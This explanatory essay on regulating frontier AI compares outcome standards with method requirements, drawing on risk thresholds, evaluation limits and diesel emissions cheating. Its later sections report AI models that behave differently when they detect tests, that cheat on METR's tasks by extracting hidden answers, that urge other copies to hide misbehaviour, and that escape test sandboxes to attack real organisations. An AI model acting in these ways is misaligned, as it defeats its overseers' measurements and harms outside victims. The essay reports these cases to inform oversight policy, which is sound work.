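When a supervisor can neither measure results nor prescribe methods, Coglianese and Lazer recommend compulsory planning and Ouchi recommends shared values. They differ because they make different assumptions about what the people being supervised know. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm generally understands better than the government how to achieve the public's goal, and a management requirement makes the firm use that knowledge. The scientists in Ouchi's laboratory don't know how to reach their goal either, so ordering them to write a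 plan would mostly produce guesses.

AI developers fall somewhere between these cases. They know far more than any regulator about how they trained their models, what their tests found and what their users do. But if they do not know whether a safeguard will stop a determined attacker, requiring them to write down their reasoning cannot tell them. Writing it down may still help them notice gaps, and it gives outsiders something to criticise.

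A government cannot easily use clan control on a company, because the government does not choose the staff and the company answers to its investors. The British and Norwegian offshore safety regulators have partly adopted it. British officials spend days on a platform with its workers and managers and, unless there is immediate danger, discuss how to fix a problem before imposing a penalty. Both agencies told the National Academies committee that this collaboration was essential to their management requirements. The committee doubted that American regulators could easily copy it, because federal rules limit private dealings with one interested group.

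### Deciding what the law requires before or after the act

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* examines when lawmakers should decide what is allowed. He calls a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule and a ban on driving at an excessive speed a standard, because under the ban a court decides what speed was excessive after the person has driven.

Setting a rule such as a speed limit is expensive at the start, because lawmakers have to find out what speed is safe. A standard avoids that expense but costs more each time it applies, because drivers have to guess what a court would say, or pay a lawyer to guess, and the court has to work out the answer. If setting the limit costs $1 million and the standard adds $1,000 to each case, the rule becomes cheaper after 1,000 cases. Kaplow concludes that how often the law will apply is central to the choice. Rules suit acts that are common and similar,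 like driving. When acts are rare or varied, lawmakers writing a rule might spend a great deal on questions that never arise, so a standard is more suitable.

Only a few companies release frontier models, and they release only a few each year, which seems to favour a standard. But the same questions come up at nearly every release, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and one careful answer to each could serve for all releases. A mistake could also do great harm, and people make more mistakes when they have to predict what the law requires. New York's repealed ban on unreasonable risk would have left developers to make that prediction.

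Leaving the content of a requirement open helps when knowledge is changing, because whoever decides the case can use what people have learned since the law passed. The European Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations works this way, so it is both a method requirement and a standard in Kaplow's sense. A regulator can also keep a method requirement current by tying it to an industry standard that engineers revise regularly. In the United States this helps less than it could, because an agency must ordinarily amend its regulation to require the later version.

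Deciding late does not require waiting for a disaster, but the no-harm rule applies only after harm has occurred, and the National Academies committee gives several reasons why the threat of liability may be too weak. Managers may expect to have left by the time anything goes wrong. Insurance or a legal cap may limit what the firm pays, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

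### How a low minimum can make products less safe

A general-purpose AI model often passes through two companies before it reaches the public. One trains the model, and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematical study of how people or firms respond to one another's choices, to model what happens when a regulator constrains one of these companies. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the work in July 2026.

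The preprint calls the first company the generalist and the second the specialist. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. The generalist builds the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist decides whether to raise it. In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes.

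Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. If the generalist contributes *g* and the final safety level is *s*, their profits are:

- generalist: *s*/2 − *g*²
- specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. The product is already at 0.5, but this rule lowers its safety level to 0.49. The generalist can stop contributing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 before it can sell. The generalist loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist does all the safety work and still makes a profit of 0.0049, so it stays in business.

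That is a small fall, but the same equations predict one for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so safety could drop by as much as a quarter. The result also holds when the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue. In the preprint's example, the generalist ends up with about 88 percent and safety again falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, for every split that gives both companies a share, some minimum lowers safety. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety.

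Regulating both companies can help everyone. With a safety minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have wanted this arrangement even without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep to it, because the specialist would save money by doing less at the last step.

Press coverage made the finding sound broader than it is. Gizmodo's headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), leaves out the condition that the minimum has to fall wholly or mainly on the company that adapts the AI model. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the theoretical model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or some other instrument. The state laws on frontier developers put their duties on the company that trains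 the AI model, so they do not create the situation in the example.

The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. This is why the companies invest in safety without a law, and why a low minimum does harm by giving one of them a reason to stop investing. Customers may pay more for a more accurate medical tool, but they are less likely to pay extra for a chatbot that is less useful to a stranger who wants to make a weapon. If revenue did not depend on safety at all, neither company in the simple version would invest anything without regulation, and even a weak minimum could only help.

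For the choice between methods and outcomes, the model's most important assumption is that companies cannot fall below the minimum, which is an outcome standard. The model includes no inspections, tests or mistakes, so it in effect assumes that the regulator can observe how safe the product is. If the specialist could fake its compliance, the generalist could no longer rely on it to make up the difference. In the example, the generalist would go back to contributing 0.25 and safety would return to 0.5, so the minimum would have no effect.

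### Fitting the rule to the problem

The National Academies committee advises regulators to choose between types of rule by considering the problem, the industry and their own capabilities. It declines to rank the types and expects regulators to need several at once. American pipeline regulation is an example of using several types to address different causes of the same accident.

Corrosion on the outside of steel pipes is well understood, and running a low-voltage current through the pipe prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so the regulator requires operators to use that method. A pipe can also split if the pressure inside is too high. The safe pressure depends on the steel, the wall thickness and the manufacturing process, all of which an operator can vary, so the regulator sets a formula for the maximum pressure and leaves the design to the operator. Damage from digging is harder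 to deal with because the danger depends on what is near the pipe. The regulator requires every operator to run a system that lets people call before they dig, and to write its own damage prevention programme.

The choice also depends on the regulator's staff. Inspectors with a checklist can visit several offshore platforms in a day, but judging a company's risk analysis takes longer and requires rarer skills. The American offshore safety agency had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities when the committee reported, while the British and Norwegian agencies employed relatively large, expert workforces for fewer than 500. A government that chose management requirements for AI because they seemed flexible might be unable to hire the people to enforce them.

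This advice is mostly reasoning from plausible assumptions, with little evidence to check it against. Several participants at the 2002 workshop thought outcome standards were probably better in the vast majority of situations. Coglianese and Nash then looked for studies comparing them with method requirements by asking the participants, searching the academic literature and appealing to an international mailing list, but they found no systematic study. The National Academies' 2018 *Summary Assessment* reported that systematic research into which types of rule work for which problems was still lacking, and that claims about their advantages were "too often anecdotal".

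A legislature can still use the theory to identify what it needs to find out about AI before it chooses. It needs to know whether a regulator can measure the safety of a developer's models, or something closely enough connected to safety, and whether anyone knows which tests and safeguards reduce the risk.

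## Can a regulator observe whether an AI developer has achieved safety?

A regulator cannot yet measure how much an AI developer's models add to the risk of a catastrophe. It can measure related things, such as how a model performs in tests and how often a developer's systems break into computers without permission. An outcome standard for catastrophe is workable only if the regulator can learn enough about the risk from these measurements.

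### Numerical limits on risk

A legislature that wanted an exact outcome standard would set a number, as some dangerous industries already do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, regulators commonly require the operator to reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

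In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death, and that a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of dying of cancer. If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal allows an extra annual risk of 1 in 2 million. Koessler and colleagues explain that the Commission uses these goals to judge whether it needs new requirements for nuclear plants in general. The Commission therefore uses the goals to write rules, which operators have to follow.

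Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a limit on extinction risk from AI by comparison with nuclear power. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if people accept a one in ten million yearly chance of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He later told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. No developer could show that it had met a limit of zero, because evidence always leaves some chance of error.

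In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to the US Senate, Russell (2023) argued that developers should have to demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. But he gave no numerical standard for safety, and he called "safe" too general and ill-defined to be a requirement yet. He proposed starting with "red lines", things a system must never do, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers.

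*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a far looser limit than Russell's by weighing the chance of extinction against the wealth that very advanced AI might create. In its main case, where AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, humanity should go ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent, which is 280,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. If the risk continues and grows as people become richer, then under the same calculation, humanity should never go ahead.

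These answers differ mainly because people disagree about how much risk a given benefit justifies, and established industries have not settled this either. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly risk ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

### Arguments for and against a limit

Many AI developers use *capability thresholds*, which require extra safeguards once a model can do some specified dangerous thing. Koessler and colleagues compare these with limits on risk itself. A limit on risk refers directly to the harm, so a regulator cannot restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. It also lets the regulator hold biological and cyber risks to the same level, and it leaves developers free to invent better safeguards. A developer that has committed to a numerical limit in advance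 will also find it harder to decide, after an alarming result, that the risk was acceptable all along.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

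A limit also gives a developer a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into steps, from having the idea to releasing the weapon, and asking a different assessor about each. No single assessor could then control the combined estimate. But errors multiply too, so if five assessors each estimate half the true probability of their step, the combined estimate will be 32 times too low.

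A regulator would also have to decide what to compare a new model with. For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, it usually makes most sense to limit the increase that a model causes. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models. If each counts its competitors' models as part of the background, each can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost no risk, although the five together add a great deal.

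Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, a numerical limit on risk should inform decisions but not determine them. Developers would use it to help choose capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds. In the biological example, a legislature would first decide how much additional risk of an attack to accept, then estimate what score in the novice trial corresponds to that risk. In practice, the developer would face a test standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its goals in a similar way.

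Some authors would shift the problem of measuring safety from the regulator to the developer. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that in mature high-risk industries, a company must show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level. Under such a rule, a regulator could stop a model's release without proving that the model was dangerous, but it would still need a way to tell a sound demonstration from a poor one.

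### Estimates in circulation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates of the danger from AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent in 2023. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

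In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, estimated the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* also quotes Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, who calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Russell has used such percentages to calculate how far the industry is from his limit. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports his claim that it is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". A 10 percent risk is ten million times one in 100 million, but this compares a total risk over an unstated period with a yearly limit.

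Abbass's criticism is fair if it means that nobody can check these figures. They are experts' judgements and may still be worth acting on. But a regulator could not use them to enforce a limit, because it would need to know how much one company's next release adds to the danger, and these figures concern the future of the whole field.

### How many safe years would be enough?

A regulator might prefer to count disasters. Suppose that each AI system has the same chance, *p*, of causing a disaster in any year, and that one system running for one year makes a *system-year*. The chance of seeing no disaster in *n* system-years is

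(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small.

Statisticians usually take the highest yearly risk reasonably consistent with a clean record to be the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance. At that value, *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *n* system-years without a disaster, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*.

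| Yearly risk the regulator wants to rule out | Disaster-free system-years needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (Russell's figure for a meltdown) | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's looser figure for extinction) | 300 million |

For extinction the method fails altogether, because nobody would be left to record the event.

Nuclear regulators have the same problem. A country with 100 reactors would need 300 years without a serious accident to show by counting accidents that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of a plant's parts. If any one of three pumps can cool a reactor, and each fails to start 1 time in 100, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. An operator can check a pump's failure rate by starting it a few hundred times.

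The calculation is right only if the pumps fail independently, and a flood could disable all three at once. Independence is even harder to establish for AI safeguards. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous questions, add a filter that blocks them and use a second model to detect misuse. A disguised question that got past the first safeguard might well get past the others, particularly if the developer built all three from similar data. So even if each safeguard let through only one attempt in 100, the developer might be wrong to claim that only one in a million would succeed.

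System-years of AI use are not independent either. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, but they have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. A thousand copies running for a year provide much less evidence of safety than a thousand separately designed systems would. Some years that look safe may not have been, because an attacker who got help from a model might take several years to build a weapon.

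A regulator may also learn little about a new model from evidence about an older one. The older model may have a clean record only because it could not do much damage, and that record stops being relevant once a new model can. The new model may also have different training, tools and users. If a developer replaces its main model every three months and the regulator starts counting again each time, the regulator would need 120,000 independent systems running throughout those three months to collect 30,000 system-years. It could count some of the old evidence if it knew which features of the new model affect the risk, but that again requires understanding why models fail.

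Counting failures works better when they are frequent and visible. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions, or about 31 times a year. A regulator could verify such a rate by watching 3 billion decisions without a failure, which would take 35 days. It would have to recognise each failure as it happened, and the decisions it watched would have to resemble the system's later ones. A legislature also has to choose its units carefully, because one failure in a billion decisions sounds much safer than 31 failures a year.

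### What a capability evaluation can show

Disasters are too rare for regulators to judge safety by counting them, so regulators have to rely on proxies. The most common proxy for AI is the capability evaluation, which is easier to interpret when a model succeeds at a dangerous task than when it fails. If novices using a model write workable plans for a biological weapon, the model can give at least that much help. Researchers call this a *lower bound* on the model's ability.

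If the novices fail, the regulator learns much less. The testers may have worded their questions badly, given the model too few tools or stopped too early. Somebody may retrain the model after release, as other researchers did with the DNA model Evo 2. Attempts may also succeed only rarely. If testers try 100 times to get dangerous help and fail every time, the success rate could still be as high as 3 percent by the 3/*n* calculation. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

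Rules based on test scores are therefore better at identifying dangerous models than at confirming that others are safe. Even a perfect measure of a model's capabilities would not measure its risk, since Koessler and colleagues note that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. They still recommend capability thresholds for now, because capabilities are much easier to evaluate than risks.

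### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Some diesel engines posed a similar problem because they were programmed to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but a model can develop this behaviour without anyone programming it.

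*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. The training appeared to work well. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

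But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so they could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a rate of 0.4 percent in tests would hold in ordinary use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as one or the other, and scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. This result shows only that the models could recognise tests when asked, which doesn't establish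 that they would notice a test unprompted and act on it.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment, but did not report a rate for either (METR, 2026). OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

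METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for an outcome standard based on misbehaviour in tests, because a fall in the measured rate could mean that a model is safer or that it hides its behaviour better. METR considers it impossible to tell which from pre-release tests alone. Telling the two apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

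### Three estimates for one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is another example of how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

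METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as expected. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it put code in its early submissions that revealed the contents of a hidden set of checks.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
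|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each choice is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown that it can find and exploit weaknesses, which might be more worrying. Leaving out the cheating attempts, which seems neutral, removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

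METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. If a legislature had banned the release of models with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under two of the scoring methods and failed under the third. The legislature would have had to specify how to score cheating as well as the limit. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

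METR still reached a conclusion about the risk. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgement may well be sensible, but it depends partly on evidence from the company being evaluated.

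OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator with legal powers could demand access without giving the developer a veto, but it would have the same trouble interpreting the cheating.

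### What incidents reveal

Regulators can also learn from harmful events that stop short of catastrophe. Safety engineers call these events *precursors* if they might have led to something worse, as a small gas leak might lead to an explosion. Two sets of AI incidents became public in July 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the attack to OpenAI's own agents, which were being tested on their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded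 that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company blamed misconfigured tests. One of the models also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Finkel, in *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution*, says that the written principles Anthropic trains its models to follow did not prevent the episode.

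These incidents showed, as tests had not, that models would attack real organisations without anyone asking them to, and that the barriers around the tests were inadequate. The Hugging Face case supports the doubt about treating copies of a model as independent, since hundreds of them took part in the same attack. It also shows that a developer can fail to notice a serious incident involving its own systems, so a regulator that relied on developers' reports could miss one too.

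It is much harder to get from such incidents to the risk of a catastrophe. The calculation would be

yearly risk of catastrophe = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer's AI agents break into companies four times a year. If 1 in 1,000 break-ins would lead to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 4 in 1,000. If 1 in a million would, the risk is 4 in a million. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a failed part will lead to a damaged reactor because they know which pumps and valves would also have to fail. Nobody has a comparable account of the steps between an AI agent breaking into a company and a disaster that kills thousands.

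The National Academies committee similarly thought that data on near misses in the oil and gas industry may not be closely enough related to major accidents to support enforceable outcome standards. One reason is that common accidents and catastrophes can have different causes. The committee observes that preventing injuries during drilling and maintenance on an offshore platform, for example, may have little discernible effect on the risk of an explosion or a capsize. An AI developer could likewise stop its agents from escaping tests without doing anything about customers who want to make a virus.

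A limit on the number of incidents would also discourage developers from looking for them. If one company searches its records and reports four break-ins, and another reports none because it did not search, the limit would punish the careful company. The committee recommends using precursor data to see whether regulation is having an effect and to help firms assess their own safety programmes. Firms have less to lose from reporting honestly when the figures do not lead directly to a penalty.

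Russell's red lines avoid some of these difficulties because they ban the incident itself, so nobody has to estimate what it might lead to. The attack on Hugging Face crossed his proposed line against breaking into other computers. Under his 2023 proposal, the provider would have to shut the system down and might also pay a fine. A regulator could enforce this outcome standard after the event, since a victim may notice an intrusion and investigators may be able to trace it.

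Russell wanted developers to prove before release that a system would not cross the lines, which again requires proving the absence of a behaviour. He also acknowledged that a system could respect every line and still do harm. For example, a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus without breaking into anybody's computer, and neither the victims nor the regulator could notice anything until people fell ill.

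## How have firms met outcome standards without achieving the outcome?

Engine makers have twice sold large numbers of diesels in the United States that met the legal emissions limit in a laboratory but exceeded it on the road, even though diesel exhaust is far easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. In New Zealand, builders put up thousands of leaking homes under a building code that specified results instead of methods. American power stations did much better under a limit on sulphur dioxide, with instruments in their chimneys recording emissions every hour.

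### Truck engines that polluted on the highway

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog, acid rain and lung disease. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much NOx a new truck engine may emit for each unit of work it does, and manufacturers may meet the limit however they like. But an engine emits different amounts at different speeds and loads, so the EPA also has to specify the test conditions. It chose a 20-minute laboratory run, the Federal Test Procedure, which imitated stop-and-go city driving.

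By the 1990s, computers controlled when fuel entered each cylinder. Injecting it earlier saves fuel but makes combustion hotter, which produces more NOx. The manufacturers' software injected fuel late under the conditions of the test and earlier during long stretches of highway driving. *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) reports that the EPA estimated the earlier injection improved fuel economy by 4 to 8 percent.

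The diesel engines emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). The companies had sold about 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone. In a statement on the case, the department put the permitted total at 2 million tons a year, so the engines exceeded it by about 65 percent. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

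The EPA says it discovered the problem in 1997, when it retested an engine that had failed an earlier test. Morriss and colleagues find this implausible. They cite a congressional staff report, which describes a 1991 meeting where Mercedes-Benz showed EPA officials that a competitor's engine changed its timing after running longer than the test lasts. A month later, a programmer told the agency that a manufacturer had hired him to write software to defeat the test. Caterpillar, one of the companies the EPA sued, helped pay for the research by Morriss and colleagues, but the congressional report reprinted some of the EPA's own memos.

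Seven manufacturers, which made 95 percent of the heavy-duty diesel engines sold in the United States, settled in October 1998. They agreed to pay civil penalties of $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine, and to spend more than $850 million on measures such as cleaner engines and rebuilding old ones. The penalty per engine was small compared with what a customer could save on fuel. If a truck used $15,000 of fuel a year, a 5 percent saving would be worth $750 a year to its owner.

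The manufacturers denied breaking the law. American law bans "defeat devices", parts that disable a vehicle's emission controls, but it is hard to say what counts as one. The EPA noted in a 1972 memo that even a carburettor changes the mixture of air and fuel depending on how someone is driving. Caterpillar said it had used its software to save fuel on the highway, "an area where we believed the regulations did not apply". If the EPA was right, the companies had created a false record by presenting engines with illegal software as compliant. If not, this was ineffective compliance, because the companies had done everything the rule demanded and the trucks polluted anyway.

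### A limit on pollution during a test

*The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash's full study of the truck engines, describes an outcome standard as requiring "the passing of a test". The EPA wanted its limit to hold beyond the 20-minute test, but companies could sell an engine once it had passed, and customers wanted power and low fuel bills. Companies therefore had a business reason to make any change that improved power or fuel economy without affecting the test result, even if it increased pollution on the highway.

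This could happen without engineers intending to deceive anyone. Caterpillar told the EPA in 1978 that "manufacturers have no choice but to design engines to meet whatever test is prescribed". Engines tuned for the American test performed badly on the European one, and European engines performed badly on the American one.

In 1995, General Motors agreed to pay $45 million over a device in 500,000 Cadillacs that increased carbon monoxide emissions when the climate control was on. The emissions test did not require the driver to turn on the climate control.

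The 1998 settlement filled many of the gaps. Manufacturers had to pass a European test with 13 steady conditions, typical of long highway journeys, and keep emissions below about 1.25 times the standard across a wide range of others. They also had to test engines already in use. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) went further, requiring manufacturers to use portable instruments to measure the exhaust of trucks from model year 2007 onwards.

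The federal laboratory test for trucks did not include some conditions in which NOx emissions rise sharply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* explains that a truck's NOx controls must be at least about 200°C to work, and they can cool below that while the truck idles or carries a light load. Because the low temperature causes the controls to fail, a company could leave this pollution untouched without programming anything to detect a test.

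### Volkswagen

The EPA ran its road tests on heavy trucks because those produced most of the pollution. It tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, and Volkswagen took advantage of this for nearly seven years.

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars that were economical, enjoyable to drive and clean enough to meet strict American emissions limits. Resources' *Measuring fuel economy and emissions* reports that some of its engines could not do all three. The company could have injected more urea, a chemical that breaks down NOx in the exhaust, but the equipment takes up space and drivers have to refill the tank. Even the larger Passat, which had a urea system from 2012, used less urea outside emissions tests than during them, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

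Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was moving as the test prescribed. *The Volkswagen Air Pollution Emissions Litigation* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on if it was, and favoured fuel economy otherwise. Coglianese and Nash report that emissions on the road reached more than 40 times the limit.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a small non-profit group, uncovered this while trying to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions. It expected cars built for the American market to prove it. In late 2012 it invited researchers to bid to test such cars, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a researcher at West Virginia University. His team tested three cars in the spring of 2013, in the laboratory and on the road, driving more than 1,500 miles in each. Two were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times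 the NOx standard and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The team delivered its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. California's air regulator tested the recalled cars and found that they still polluted too much. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the regulator that the cars contained a defeat device. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EPA counted about 500,000 of them in the United States.

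Volkswagen's chief executive resigned, and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment, about $29,000 for each affected car in the United States, although much of the money went towards buying the cars back. In 2017 Volkswagen also pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay a further $4.3 billion.

### Europe's tests on public roads

European regulators began work on a road test in 2011, after finding that diesel cars emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The Volkswagen scandal later made the problem politically urgent. Since September 2017, manufacturers seeking EU approval for a new model have had to drive it on public roads with portable emissions instruments attached. The requirement has covered all new cars since September 2019. The trip takes 90 to 120 minutes and includes roughly equal distances in town, in the country and on motorways.

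Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the EU allowed a margin in road tests. The laboratory limit for a diesel car was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and the first road limit was 2.1 times that, or 168 milligrams. Regulators later cut the road limit to about one and a half times the laboratory limit. Many diesels had been emitting several times the laboratory limit on the road, so 168 milligrams was still a constraint, though environmental groups complained that the margin excused cars that broke the law.

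The road test made software like Volkswagen's much less useful, since a car that is clean only on rollers now fails. Independent measurements have found that diesels approved under the new rules emit far less NOx on the road than earlier diesels. The test still has limits, including on temperature, altitude and how hard the driver accelerates, and a manufacturer could design a car that pollutes more outside them.

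The EU also changed who checks the results. National authorities used to approve cars made by their own industries, and a car approved in one member state could be sold in all of them. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on the market, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

### Coglianese's four limits

Coglianese describes four kinds of weakness in outcome standards in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review: conflict, fraud and gaming, teaching to the test, and tunnel vision. By conflict he means that outcome standards do not end disputes, and companies and environmental groups have often taken the EPA to court over them. The diesel cases are his main examples of fraud and gaming.

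A firm teaches to the test when it meets the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best, even if this does less for the public. Tunnel vision is a regulator's mistake of focusing on one goal and overlooking others. For example, American rules once required medicine containers to resist children, and companies complied with lids that many adults also found hard to open. Some adults then left the bottles open, which increased the danger of poisoning. Regulators eventually required containers that children could not open and adults could.

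Air bags saved many people but also killed some children and smaller adults in minor accidents, a danger the standard did not account for. The original test used crash dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed air bags that inflated with enough force for an average man. As with the medicine bottles, the regulator could correct the test because people noticed the harm and could tell what had caused it. China's limit on how many harmless questions a chatbot may refuse is a precaution against the same kind of mistake.

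### New Zealand's leaky homes

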